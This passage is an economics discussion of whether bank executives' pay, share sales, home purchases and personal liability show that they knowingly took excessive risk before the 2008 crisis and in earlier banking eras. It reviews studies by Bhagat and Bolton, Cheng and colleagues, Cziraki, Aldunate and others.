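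They tested whether pay had encouraged executives to gamble at shareholders' expense. If it had, executives should have gained over the whole period while long-term shareholders lost. If the risks were unforeseen, both should have lost. To measure executives' gains, they added net share sales to salary and bonus and subtracted the fall in the value of the chief executives' shares in 2008. They repeated the calculation from two later starting dates.

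| All 14 institutions, $ million | From 2000 | From 2002 | From 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net share sales | 1,771 | 1,398 | 1,132 |
| Salary and bonus | 891 | 667 | 469 |
| Fall in the value of their shares in 2008 | −2,014 | −2,014 | −2,014 |
| Net payoff | +649 | +52 | −412 |
| Institutions with a positive net payoff | 10 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

By this test, the evidence favors poor incentives if one starts in 2000 and unforeseen risk if one starts in 2004. Bhagat and Bolton note that the loss from 2004 is due to Lehman, where Fuld came out $487 million behind, and they conclude that the evidence as a whole supports the incentive view. But the result changes almost mechanically with the starting year, because the loss is the same in every column while an earlier start adds years of pay and sales that can eventually exceed it.

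Whether Fuld gained or lost money from 2000 to 2008 depends on the method used. Bhagat and Bolton calculate that he lost $311 million, while Bebchuk and colleagues calculate that he gained $222 million. They broadly agree on how much cash he received, $485 million and $523 million respectively, and part of that gap comes from adjusting for inflation. But they disagree about what to subtract from the cash. Bebchuk and colleagues subtract the $301 million that he owned at the start of 2000. Bhagat and Bolton subtract the $796 million that his shares lost in 2008. He had gained most of that amount on paper during the boom, so their method counts the loss of those gains without having counted the gains themselves.

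At other companies, the same method may understate executives' losses, because it counts only the losses of whoever was in charge in 2008. Maurice Greenberg ran AIG in 2000, when his stake was worth about $3.3 billion. Someone else was running the company by 2008, so the calculation includes a loss of only $20 million for AIG and leaves out whatever Greenberg lost on his shares after he left. The loss counted for Merrill Lynch is also only $20 million, because Stan O'Neal had gone by the end of 2007. With such large omissions, the $649 million total is a poor guide to whether the people who led these companies came out ahead.

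Bhagat and Bolton became more cautious about cause and effect. In their 2011 draft, they wrote that pay incentives "led to" excessive risk-taking. In the abstract of the published version, *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (2014), they wrote only that the two "are correlated", now using three measures of how much risk the banks took.

### Whether the big banks' executives sold unusually much

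For comparison, Bhagat and Bolton also looked at smaller lenders, 49 of which received TARP money later than the first group and 37 of which received none. To allow for differences in size, they divided each chief executive's net stock sales by the value of that executive's holdings at the start of the period.

| Median net sales as a percentage of initial holdings | From 2000 | From 2002 | From 2004 |
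|---|---|---|---|
| 14 large institutions | 59.7 | 21.9 | 11.8 |
| 49 lenders that received TARP money later | 17.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| 37 lenders that received none | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

After adjusting for common patterns in share returns, Bhagat and Bolton found that shares of the lenders without TARP money also beat those of the 14 large institutions, by about 0.035% a day over 2000–2008, or roughly 9% a year. Banks seem to have done better where chief executives kept their shares.

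This is stronger evidence than the net payoffs, because it does not depend on one starting date. However, the group without TARP money includes banks that failed. Washington Mutual and IndyMac failed in 2008, before the program existed. Corus also failed, even though its chief executive, Robert Glickman, held on to almost all his shares, as critics of cashing out would have wanted. He started with $116 million in shares, against an average of $25 million in this group. He sold only about $0.2 million worth on balance over the whole period, and lost $107 million in 2008 alone.

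Among the 14 large institutions, net share sales also did not clearly separate those that fared badly from those that fared well. Net sales were largest relative to initial holdings at Countrywide, where they were six times as large, followed by Lehman, the Bank of New York and Wells Fargo. Countrywide and Lehman collapsed or had to sell themselves, while the other two came through the crisis in comparatively good shape. At AIG, which needed one of the largest rescues, the chief executives spent $7 million more on buying shares than they received from selling them.

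Goldman Sachs required its executives to keep 75% of the shares they received until they retired. Its chief executives sold relatively little, and the bank survived. Wells Fargo also survived, although its chief executives started with $133 million in shares and sold a net $172 million.

The ratio is also open to question, because an executive who starts with a small holding and then receives many shares as pay will sell a lot relative to that holding, even if he keeps most of the shares he receives. Large banks generally paid more than small ones, so their executives would tend to have higher ratios even if they were no more eager to sell.

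### What a sale says about an executive's beliefs

Bhagat and Bolton found that from 2000 to 2008, the chief executives of the 14 institutions sold shares 2,048 times and bought them on the open market only 73 times. They sold $3.5 billion worth, nearly a hundred times the $36 million worth they bought. About $32 million of the buying came in 24 purchases in 2008, all but two of them after the Treasury announced that it would put money into the banks.

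In *What Did Bank CEOs Know And When Did They Know It?*, the economist Simon Johnson took these figures as evidence that the executives were "more knaves than fools". He argued that they would have kept their shares or bought more if they had believed in what their banks were doing, and that the lopsided trading strongly suggested they thought the shares were overvalued.

Another economist, Arnold Kling, explained a serious weakness in this reading in a reply for Econlib (2011). An executive who receives much of his pay in shares already has both his job and his savings tied to one company, so it is prudent to sell some of the shares when he can, whatever he thinks of the bank. He has little reason to buy more on the open market, and frequent trading in his own company's shares could get him into legal trouble. Bhagat and Bolton concede that executives sell to diversify their wealth and turn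 pay into cash, but they consider this only part of the explanation.

The comparison of sales with purchases also leaves out the main way executives acquire shares. They spent $1.7 billion exercising options, and counting that as buying lowers the ratio of sales to purchases from a hundred to one to about two to one. Share grants are missing altogether. In a blog comment, one of Johnson's readers reported that the chief executive of Johnson & Johnson, a large healthcare company, had sold 240,000 shares in two years and bought none. That is a single case, but the study lacks figures from industries that did not collapse, and without them nobody can tell whether the ratio at banks was unusual.

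The timing of the trades gives Kling another argument, because they don't follow the pattern he expected of dishonest executives, which was to buy shares in the early years and sell them in the later ones. Chief executives of the 14 institutions sold a net $255 million in 2000, $474 million in 2005, $144 million in 2006 and $308 million in 2007. The 2007 figure includes Countrywide's Angelo Mozilo, who reported more than thirty times that year exercising exactly 70,000 options and immediately selling the same number of shares. His settled case with the SEC remains the clearest sign of selling by someone who may have known of trouble, but it should not be generalized to the other thirteen companies.

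The chief executives also kept many of their shares. They lost about $2 billion on these in 2008 and still held more than $900 million in shares at the end of the year. Fahlenbrach and Stulz likewise found that bank chiefs in general did not reduce their holdings before the crisis. But keeping shares does not prove good judgement. A reader of Econlib pointed out that the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate treat holding too many of one's own company's shares as a sign of overconfidence.

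An executive who sells shares for a sensible reason, such as diversification, still keeps the proceeds if his bank fails. He therefore has less to fear from a risky strategy than his remaining stake suggests.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023, was among the smaller lenders in Bhagat and Bolton's study. From 2000 to 2008, its chief executives sold a net $12.6 million of shares, nearly three times their initial holdings, and the bank survived that crisis. By 2023 it had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Alarmed depositors withdrew their money.

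A Federal Reserve review of the failure, published in April 2023, found that senior managers' pay through 2022 had depended on short-term earnings and returns on equity, and had included no measure of risk. It also found that the managers had focused on short-run profits and removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. This evidence is more specific than anything in the studies of Bear Stearns and Lehman, because it identifies a decision that the pay plan would have rewarded. It doesn't show that pay motivated the decision, since the managers may have removed the hedges because they expected rates to fall.

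The sale that attracted the most attention was small. On 27 February 2023, eleven days before Silicon Valley Bank failed, its chief executive, Greg Becker, exercised options on 12,451 shares and sold the shares for about $3.6 million, according to his SEC filing. He made about $2.3 million after paying to exercise the options. He had scheduled the trade in a plan he adopted on 26 January. The timing looks bad, but he would have had good reason to sell far more if he had known that the bank would fail within two weeks.

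## What bankers' private trades show about their beliefs

Bankers' share sales don't clearly show what they believed, but their decisions about their own homes provide another test. If they knew before 2007 that house prices were about to collapse, they had good reason to protect themselves as homeowners, and their pay contracts didn't prevent them from doing so.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used this idea to study 400 people who worked in mortgage securitization, the business of turning pools of home loans into securities for investors. They tested whether these people knew that a large housing crash was likely and imminent, which they called full awareness. Ing-Haw Cheng also co-wrote *Yesterday's Heroes*, the study of pay and risk.

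### Finding the managers and their homes

Cheng and colleagues chose 400 people from the public list of 1,760 who had registered for the industry's main conference, in Las Vegas in January 2006. They chose at random, but included extra people from firms at the center of the crisis, such as Lehman, Countrywide and AIG. Most of the 400 were vice presidents, senior vice presidents or managing directors. The sample included 161 people from firms that issued mortgage securities and 239 from firms that invested in them.

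Property deeds and tax assessments are public in the United States, so the economists could trace the homes that each person owned between 2000 and 2010. They did the same for two comparison groups of 400 people each. The first group was stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar financial firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The second group was lawyers outside real estate law, whom the economists matched to the managers by age and place of work.

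"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" studies middle managers because they were closest to the mortgage market. In later lawsuits, the emails that called mortgage securities garbage came mostly from people who put such securities together, and rarely from top executives.

### More houses at the top of the market

House prices in twenty large American cities doubled from 2000 to 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. Someone who foresaw the fall might still have kept his house, because moving is expensive and the timing of a crash is hard to guess, but he did not have to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one. The economists therefore counted such purchases as well as sales. They excluded purchases of first homes because people tend to buy those at a certain stage of life.

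| Per 100 homeowners | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

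The managers did not sell ahead of the crash. After adjusting for age and for who already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that managers sold slightly less often than analysts in all three years, though chance could explain the differences. In 2005 the managers bought second homes or more expensive homes at a higher rate than the analysts, by 6.8 purchases per 100 homeowners (significant at the 1% level). They also bought 3.7 more per 100 than the lawyers, but that difference was not significant.

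The evidence that managers were more optimistic than other people is weaker than the evidence that they were no more cautious. Managers were already buying more homes than the analysts in 2002, well before the height of the boom. In a comparison limited to people at the same 19 firms, the difference for 2004–2005 shrank to 2.5 homes and was no longer statistically significant, although it was large in the two years before and the two years after. In Southern California, where prices rose and fell much further than in New York, managers bought 21.8 more homes a year per 100 homeowners than analysts in 2004–2005, compared with 5.5 more in New York. But the Southern California comparison includes only 52 people.

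Cheng and colleagues compared each person's results with what he would have earned by keeping the homes he had in 2000 and never trading. On average, all three groups would have done better without trading. Trading cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts, which was significant at the 5% level, and 1.8 points more than it cost the lawyers, which was not. Managers at the firms whose shares fell most in the crisis did 6.7 points worse than those at the firms that held up best. Managers at issuers did 6 points worse than managers at investors, although one would expect the people selling the securities to be the most likely to know if the market was rotten.

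### Bonuses, mortgages and hidden bets

A manager with a large bonus might buy a beach house even if he expects its price to fall. The managers' average income, as stated on mortgage applications, rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the analysts. But a manager who foresaw the crash would also have expected his bonuses to end, and would have spent less relative to his income. Instead, the average home the managers bought cost 3.2 times their income before 2004 and 3.4 times during the boom. In 2007 and 2008 they were also quicker than the other groups to sell homes they had bought in 2004–2006, apparently because many had lost their jobs. They seem to have expected their high incomes to last. The income figures are rough, though, and probably too low.

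A house bought with a mortgage can also resemble shares in an indebted bank. In some states, a lender can take the house of a borrower who defaults but usually cannot pursue the borrower's other wealth. A buyer there who puts down little money keeps any gain, while the lender bears much of a large loss. A manager who feared a crash might still have bought houses on those terms. But the median loan stayed near 80% of the purchase price throughout, and Cheng and colleagues found little sign that managers favored those states more than analysts did.

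Public records do not show whether managers bet against housing in other ways, such as by selling homebuilders' shares short. Such bets would have been an imprecise hedge against a fall in the value of a particular house, and it makes little sense to buy a second home with the intention of hedging it.

The study also does not test for two kinds of knowledge. Managers were not subprime borrowers, so their home purchases are little evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. A trader could have knowingly sold investors securities backed by bad loans and still expected house prices in his own suburb to hold. He could also have thought a crash possible but unlikely. When prices are rising by more than 10% a year, a one-in-ten chance of a 30% fall takes only three percentage points off the expected return. A homebuyer might reasonably accept that risk, even though it could be far too large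 for a highly leveraged bank.

The study is therefore strong evidence that bankers were mistaken about the crash itself, but much weaker evidence that they saw no serious risk in what they were doing.

### What houses reveal that shares do not

Unlike bank stock, a house isn't awarded as part of a bonus that takes five years to vest. Selling one doesn't alarm the bank's investors, and keeping one isn't a sign of loyalty to an employer, which leads some people to hold its stock. A house is also a large enough share of most families' wealth to make them think about the price. In that sense, the managers had their own money at risk as homeowners, on terms no board had designed, but this did not make them careful.

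It is less clear whether the result applies to chief executives. Cheng and colleagues mention the "London Whale" affair of 2012, when JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, realized relatively late how large a position his traders had built up. If chief executives generally knew less than their traders about mortgages, then the bosses of traders who failed to foresee the crash probably failed to foresee it too. But chief executives decide how much their banks borrow and how easily lenders can withdraw their money. They may understand those dangers better than any trader, and data on house purchases would not show whether they do.

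### Share sales after house prices turned

Evidence on the top executives themselves must come mostly from their share sales. *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the Financial Crisis* (Cziraki, 2011) made those sales more informative by comparing them across banks. If executives sold only to diversify their wealth, those at the banks most exposed to housing should have sold no more than usual when the housing market turned down.

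Cziraki sorted 100 large American banks into groups by how their shares performed between July 2007 and December 2008. He treated the worst group, which included banks that had left the stock exchange through merger or failure, as the most exposed. He then examined how insiders (executives and directors) had traded their own banks' shares. The key date is May 2006, when an index of house prices in twenty cities fell for the first time since 2000. Bank shares and the cost of insuring bank debt did not react strongly until about a year later.

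In 2004 and 2005, insiders at the most and least exposed banks traded similarly. In 2006, insiders at the most exposed banks sold between $4.8 million and $7 million more per bank than those at the least exposed, an increase of 30–40% on their usual yearly sales. Chief executives of the most exposed banks sold about an extra 9% of their holdings, compared with a normal 4% a year. These differences were statistically significant and remained after Cziraki controlled for pay, bank size and past share returns.

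Cziraki repeated the test, this time measuring exposure by how closely a bank's shares moved with an index of low-rated mortgage securities. In the first three quarters in which house prices fell, insiders at the most exposed banks sold 28%, 46% and 31% more than their average. Independent directors, who did not have to hold shares, increased their selling more than executives did. The published version, Cziraki (2018), reports that insiders at exposed banks were 20% more likely to sell from mid-2006, and that the pattern was stronger for chief executives.

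Cziraki's results fit Fahlenbrach and Stulz's finding that chief executives did not sell unusually much in 2007, since Cziraki found no consistent difference between chief executives in that year either. The extra selling was limited and came earlier, before the period Fahlenbrach and Stulz counted. A chief executive who sold his usual 4% and another 9% still had 87% of his shares when the crisis began. He would probably have sold more if he had expected the bank to fail.

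Cziraki concludes that insiders believed in their banks' mortgage investments until house prices began to fall. This supports the view that mistaken belief drove the lending of 2004 and 2005. It also supports the cash-out explanation for what came next, since insiders reduced their own exposure while other investors still thought the banks were sound.

These findings call for caution because Cziraki mostly classified banks by results that nobody could have known in 2006. He also tested whether an investor could have profited by buying the banks whose insiders had sold unusually little and betting against the others. This strategy would have earned roughly 30–50% a year during the crisis after adjusting for risk, but most of these results have t-statistics of only 1.3 to 1.6 in the draft, below the level of about 2 that economists usually require.

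### Did the top executives sell before the peak?

Peydró, Akin and Marin (2016), in *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, argue that top executives understood the danger earlier. At 170 banks, they counted share sales by the chairman, chief executive, finance chief, operating chief and president from January 2005 to March 2006, before house prices peaked. For each additional standard deviation by which these executives increased their sales, the bank's return in the crisis was 7.3 percentage points lower, or 13.3 points lower if the bank had above-average exposure to real estate. Sales by independent directors and lower-ranking officers had no significant relation to later returns.

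That last result affects how to interpret the evidence from homes. If only the most senior executives understood how much risk their bank was taking, middle managers could have bought second homes in good faith while their superiors were selling shares.

The two studies of share sales disagree about when the telling sales took place:

| | Cziraki | Peydró and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 100 | 170 |
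| Sales before house prices peaked | No difference between exposed and other banks in 2004–2005 | Heavier selling by top executives from January 2005 to March 2006 goes with worse returns in the crisis |
| Sales after the peak | Heavier at exposed banks from mid-2006 | Sales from July 2006 to June 2007 do not predict returns in the crisis |

Peydró and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different banks, different insiders and different methods. They also theorize that executives who expect a crash sell well before it and then stop, because selling just ahead of bad news could lead to prosecution and because investors dislike seeing managers reduce their stakes. If so, the lack of unusual selling in 2007 doesn't show that executives failed to foresee the crash. But under this theory, both selling and not selling can count as evidence of foresight, so the conclusion depends heavily on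 which dates are examined. Cziraki found heavy selling in a period when the theory predicts little.

The amounts were also modest. At the median bank, the top executives together sold shares worth 0.12% of the company over those fifteen months, while in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample the median chief executive alone had a stake equivalent to 1%. The main measure takes sales over the fifteen months and subtracts sales over the previous twelve, so even steady selling would count as an increase, but the economists found similar results with other measures.

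Peydró and colleagues also checked whether banks whose executives had sold became more careful after house prices peaked. These banks did not cut their borrowing, real estate lending or dividends any more than other banks did. Taken at face value, this fits the cash-out explanation, in which executives protected themselves and left the bank exposed. But Peydró and colleagues allow for other reasons. A bank cannot shrink its loans quickly, its managers may fear falling behind rivals, and even a top executive may lack the power to change course. Executives who had sold simply to diversify would also have had no reason to make their banks more careful.

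Of the studies of private trades, this one gives the least support to the view that bankers were mistaken about the risks. It suggests that top executives knew which banks were riskier, but not that they expected a collapse.

### Options kept too long

Other researchers try to measure executives' optimism from how long they hold their stock options. Executives cannot sell these options, so a cautious one would normally exercise them once they have vested and the share price is far above the exercise price, then move the money into other investments. The economists Malmendier and Tate therefore class chief executives who keep such options as overconfident. A common threshold is a share price 67% above the exercise price, so an executive who can buy at $30 and still holds the options when the shares reach about $50 would count as overconfident.

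In *CEO overconfidence and financial crisis*, Ho, Huang, Lin and Yen (2016) applied this kind of measure to American banks from 1994 to 2009. Banks with overconfident chief executives were more likely to loosen lending standards and increase leverage before a crisis, and they did worse during it. This is stronger evidence for mistaken belief than a comparison of stakes is, because it links the executives' supposed optimism to decisions their banks made before the losses.

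An executive's holdings are hard to use as evidence of his beliefs because they also give him a financial stake in the bank. Luo and Song treated exercisable options as an incentive to take risks, but a researcher looking for overconfidence could treat much the same options as a sign of optimism. An executive may keep his options because he believes in his bank, or because he has plenty of money elsewhere and likes the gamble, and company filings do not show which. Using holdings to measure belief, and then using belief to explain why executives with large holdings took risks, is therefore close to circular.

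### When pay shapes belief

Pay may also influence what bankers believe, so mistaken belief and bad incentives need not be rival explanations. A motivated belief is one that a person holds partly because it is comfortable or profitable. A banker whose bonus depends on mortgages has a reason to be convinced by arguments that they are safe, and he need not be lying when he repeats them. Cheng and colleagues cite the economist Roland Bénabou, who argues that such wishful thinking can spread through an organization until its members are collectively blind to bad news.

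The evidence from homes cannot rule out that pay distorted managers' beliefs. Cheng and colleagues point out that if managers had protected their own homes, this would have shown that pay had not distorted their beliefs. They did not, so they were mistaken about the housing market, but the reason could be bad luck, bad models or their bonuses. The poor results of managers at issuers fit motivated belief, because these managers profited most directly from selling the securities. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that optimists chose to work at issuers.

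In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers, who knew property well but did not work in securitization, had done better with their own homes than the securitization managers. This suggests that the mistake was not inevitable, but the comparison deserves little weight because the published paper leaves it out.

An experiment can test the effect of pay more directly, because the researcher decides who receives which contract. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper had experienced commercial bank loan officers in India assess real loan applications under different pay schemes. When the scheme penalized bad loans more lightly, the officers rated the same loans, given the same information, as less risky than when their pay depended on how the loans performed.

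A low rating may be an excuse for approving a loan rather than a sincere belief, and the sums involved were tiny compared with a chief executive's fortune. But the result makes it harder to treat a sincere mistake as proof that incentives were harmless. It also complicates the case for large stakes, because a banker with most of his wealth in his bank has equally strong reasons to look for dangers and to hope there are none.

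## What happened when the law changed how much bankers could lose

Until the 1930s, most shareholders of American banks were subject to double liability. If their bank failed, they could lose what they had paid for their shares and also owe the bank's creditors up to the shares' par value (the face amount printed on them). *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) traces the rule back to 1817. Senator John Sherman, who helped design the national banking system of the 1860s, said the rule was meant to "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous ...". In 1930 it applied to every national bank and to the state-chartered banks of 34 states, according to *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018).

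Executives largely choose how many of their bank's shares to keep, but they have much less say over their state's laws. Comparing similar bankers under different laws therefore gives better evidence of how exposure to losses affects the way they run their banks than comparing bankers with different shareholdings.

### A loss beyond the stake

In the earlier two-plan example, an executive with 1% of the bank and $50m elsewhere chose the risky plan, despite its one-in-ten chance of wiping out his stake. The table shows what would change his mind, again assuming logarithmic utility.

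| His wealth, $m | Safe plan | Risky plan, good outcome | Risky plan, bad outcome | Certain sum equal to the risky plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He owns 1% | 120 | 150 | 50 | 134 | Risky |
| The board gives him another 1% | 190 | 250 | 50 | 213 | Risky |
| He owns 1% and owes $40m if the bank fails | 120 | 150 | 10 | 114 | Safe |
| He owes $40m, but $45m of the couple's $50m is legally his wife's | 120 | 150 | 45 | 133 | Risky |

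The banker would still gamble if his stake were doubled, because he would have $50m left if the bank failed. He would refuse if he were liable for more than about $34m and creditors could collect it.

Shareholders with many investments would react much less. If they together owed $4bn when the bank failed, the risky plan's expected value to them would fall from $9bn to $8.6bn, still above the $7bn they expect from the safe plan. The amount they owed would have to exceed $20bn before they preferred the safe plan. Double liability should therefore work best where the people who run the bank own a good part of it and have other wealth that creditors can claim.

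### New England bankers and their wives' property

In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied New England banks from 1867 to 1880, when the law changed what creditors could take from bankers but not the bankers' shareholdings. Under the old common law, much of a woman's property passed to her husband when they married, and his creditors could take it. In the nineteenth century, American states began to let married women keep their own property, out of reach of their husbands' creditors. The laws in the study protected bankers who married after the laws took effect.

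Suppose two bankers own the same number of shares, and each has a wife with an inheritance. One married shortly before his state's law changed and the other shortly after. If both banks fail and their creditors pursue the two men personally, the first couple can lose the inheritance, while the second couple keeps it. Like the man in the last row of the table, the second banker has as much invested in his bank as the first but less to lose if it fails.

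Koudijs and his co-authors compared banks whose managers had married after the law changed with banks whose managers had not. Managers who married after the change were better protected from losses, and their banks had higher leverage. These banks were also slower to recognize losses, keeping bad loans on their books at values the borrowers would never repay. They made more risky loans and more fraudulent ones. When the Long Depression of 1873–1878 came, they lost more capital and deposits.

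Men who married later were often younger, and young bankers might be reckless under any law. But states passed their laws in different years, so men who married at the same time could be under different rules. Koudijs and colleagues also found the strongest effects among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, and youth alone would not produce that pattern. The men who married into money after a law might still have been bolder than those who had done so before it, though it is hard to see why.

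Fahlenbrach and Stulz could observe only how banks' risks turned out in the 2008 crisis, but the New England study found differences both in how banks behaved and in what they lost. It is also a better test of the mistaken-belief explanation. If bankers took risks because they misjudged them, protecting their wives' money should not have changed how they lent. The results fit risk-shifting much better, unless bankers with more to lose also looked harder for danger.

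The fear of having to pay personally can plausibly deter bankers from hiding losses or making fraudulent loans, because they do these things knowingly. It is less clear that the same fear would correct an error that nearly everyone in an industry shares, such as the belief before 2007 that house prices across the country would not fall sharply.

### Single and double liability compared

Research on double liability covers many more banks, but most of it compares states with different laws rather than bankers in the same place under different laws. In *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, Esty (1998) studied 84 publicly traded banks in California, Illinois and Missouri from 1900 to 1915. Banks under stricter liability had less volatile shares and assets, and held a smaller proportion of risky assets. They were also less likely to move into risky assets after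 their net worth had fallen, as one would expect if liability curbs risk-shifting. In *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I*, Grossman and Imai found that British banks whose shareholders would owe more in a failure also seemed to take less risk between 1878 and 1912.

The largest test comes from the Great Depression. Aldunate and his co-authors collected data on about 4,200 state-chartered banks in twelve states. Six of these states, including New Jersey, Virginia and Missouri, had ordinary limited liability, then called single liability. The economists paired them with neighboring states that had double liability. They compared banks of similar size within the same Federal Reserve district, because small banks failed far more often and the regional Reserve banks responded to the Depression very differently.

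| Type of distress | How much more common at single-liability banks |
|---|---|
| All distress, including temporary closures and emergency share issues | 29% |
| Permanent closure | 20% |
| Takeover by another bank | 69% |

Aldunate and colleagues used national banks to check whether the difference arose because the single-liability states had worse local economies. National banks had double liability and the same regulations everywhere, so if local economies were the cause, national banks in those states should have suffered more too. The main result held in this comparison. The researchers also found no sign that the single-liability states regulated their banks more loosely in other ways.

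There are two reasons for some caution about this result. First, the gap is largest for takeovers, and the economists count every acquired bank as a failure. That is reasonable for the Depression, when supervisors often dealt with a weak bank by finding a buyer, but some acquired banks may have been sound. Second, the sample has thousands of banks but only eight pairs of neighboring areas, so an unnoticed difference between a few states could affect the result considerably.

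The study settles whether fewer failures would reflect a change in behavior, a question that research on bank capital has trouble answering. A bank with more equity can absorb larger losses, so it will fail less often even if its managers behave exactly as before. Under double liability, the extra money arrives only after a bank has failed, so it can't prevent the failure. If double-liability banks failed less often, either the people running them or the depositors deciding whether to withdraw must have acted differently.

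### Where double liability did not restrain banks

Other studies of the same rule found weaker effects or none. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when trouble was widespread. In his state-level data for 1892–1930, single-liability states had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, especially in 1930. The crisis finding contradicts the results for the Depression as a whole. His data combine large and small banks and compare farm states with industrial ones. The comparison of individual banks in neighboring states therefore deserves more weight, although it covers only one crisis and Grossman's data cover several.

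Anderson and his co-authors offer a reason why double liability might not make banks more careful. It gives shareholders more to lose, but it also protects depositors, since the money collected from shareholders goes to repay them. Protected depositors have less reason to watch the bank and threaten to withdraw their money. In the paper's model, the greater risk to shareholders makes the bank more careful, while weaker monitoring by depositors makes it less careful, so the net effect could go either way.

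Economists tested the effect of double liability by comparing New York, which had it for state banks, with New Jersey, which did not. State banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve followed the same rules on capital and reserves as national banks. The economists measured how these state banks differed from national banks in each state, then compared the two differences. From the end of 1925 to the middle of 1929, banks under double liability held no more cash or equity, relative to their assets, than banks under single liability, and the point estimates were slightly lower for banks under double liability.

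During the Depression, depositors stayed longer at double-liability banks. Single-liability banks lost an extra 2.75% of their deposits in an average half-year, about as much as the median bank lost in total. Anderson and colleagues take this as a sign that double liability had weakened depositor discipline. Aldunate and his co-authors see a similar outflow in their own data but attribute it to single-liability banks being in worse shape.

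Although the two teams reached different conclusions, Aldunate and his co-authors also found that in 1928 single-liability banks had no more leverage and no less cash than other banks. If they were riskier, the risk must have come from the loans they made or from gambles they took once losses had begun. Balance sheets from the period show little about loan quality, so the New York and New Jersey comparison could easily have missed such risk. The comparison is still good evidence that double liability did not make banks hold more capital or cash.

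In *Extended Liability at Early American Banks*, Bodenhorn (2015) found that moving to double liability changed bank leverage in New York and Pennsylvania. Anderson and his co-authors cite him as finding that leverage rose. Depositors who could collect from shareholders were presumably content with less capital in the bank. By contrast, *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) found that banks whose shareholders had extra liability used less leverage and took less risk in the years around the New Deal.

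Sweden provides a stronger exception, because shareholders in some of its banks had unlimited liability, meaning they owed all of a failed bank's debts. According to *Unlimiting Unlimited Liability*, these banks competed aggressively after an 1897 act removed the other legal differences between them and limited-liability banks. They borrowed more and held less cash than their limited-liability rivals. Their shareholders earned higher returns and, because they could lose more, used a set of controls to watch managers closely.

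Who owns the shares also matters. Bodenhorn found more concentrated shareholdings at banks with double liability. By the 1920s, however, stock ownership had spread widely, and many shareholders had no part in running their bank. *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders* (Wilson and Kane, 1996) argues that this scattered ownership had undermined the long-standing rule. When banks collapsed in the Depression, these shareholders received bills for decisions they had not made. Their resentment helped to end the rule soon after 1933, when federal deposit insurance seemed to make it unnecessary.

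### When managers themselves had to pay

Double liability should have had the most effect on the people making the decisions. Aldunate and his co-authors note that managers and directors of the period typically owned a substantial part of their banks, so it fell heavily on them. Anderson and Choi studied bank presidents in the Panic of 1893. The law required these presidents to own shares in their banks and made them liable if the bank failed. They found that banks whose presidents had greater liability managed their risks more conservatively and were less likely to suffer runs or fail.

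A Dutch bank went further and made its bankers personally guarantee individual deals. Mulder and Koudijs (2024), in *Bankers' Skin-in-the-game and Bank Risk-Taking*, found the records in the archive of the Nederlandsche Handel-Maatschappij, a forerunner of ABN AMRO. In the 1920s the bank underwrote new shares and bonds, promising to buy whatever investors did not want. It earned a fee of about 3% when an issue sold, but about 40% of the issues failed to sell in full and left the bank holding the unsold securities.

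The bank's president, directors and secretary each guaranteed a small part of an issue with their own money, in the proportions 100, 80 and 60. In 1918 the secretary, whose base income was 8,000 guilders, spent 5,000 on one failed issue. Such a guarantee works like the reverse of a stock option, since the banker can gain only a small fee but can lose many times as much.

Larger issues came with larger guarantees, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of the guarantee with the effect of size. But the guarantees rose in steps, with each banker's share jumping once an issue passed a certain size, even though the issue was hardly different from one just below that size. Mulder and Koudijs compared issues on either side of these steps.

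| Issues where the bank led the underwriting, 1919–1930 | Just below a step | Just above a step |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own guarantee, guilders | 951,000 | 1,024,000 |
| Average guarantee per banker, guilders | 17,700 | 22,400 |
| Issues that succeeded | 51% | 68% |

They estimate that a further 8,000 guilders at risk for each banker raised the amount investors subscribed by about 23 percentage points, when the median issue just sold out. They conclude that bankers chose better issues when they had more of their own money in them. The company figures support this only weakly. Firms with larger guarantees behind them were somewhat older, but did not have significantly less debt or larger reserves. Bankers with more at stake may also have worked harder to sell an issue after accepting it, which would have helped the bank too but would not show that they had chosen more carefully.

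Even so, this is a rare test of how bankers act when they can lose their own money on a specific decision. The Dutch bankers knew which deal would cost them money and could refuse it, whereas a bank executive's shares rise and fall with thousands of decisions, most of them made by other people.

### Bonus rules since the crisis

After 2008, governments changed when and in what form bankers receive their bonuses, rather than bringing back double liability. Britain's financial regulator acted early, applying its Remuneration Code to the largest banks from January 2010 and to many more firms a year later. The extended Code required firms to defer at least 40% of a senior banker's bonus, or 60% of a very large one, for three years or more, and to pay half of the bonus in shares or similar instruments. Firms could cancel deferred pay if results turned bad. From 2015, the rules also required contracts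 to let banks claw back bonuses for at least seven years after the award.

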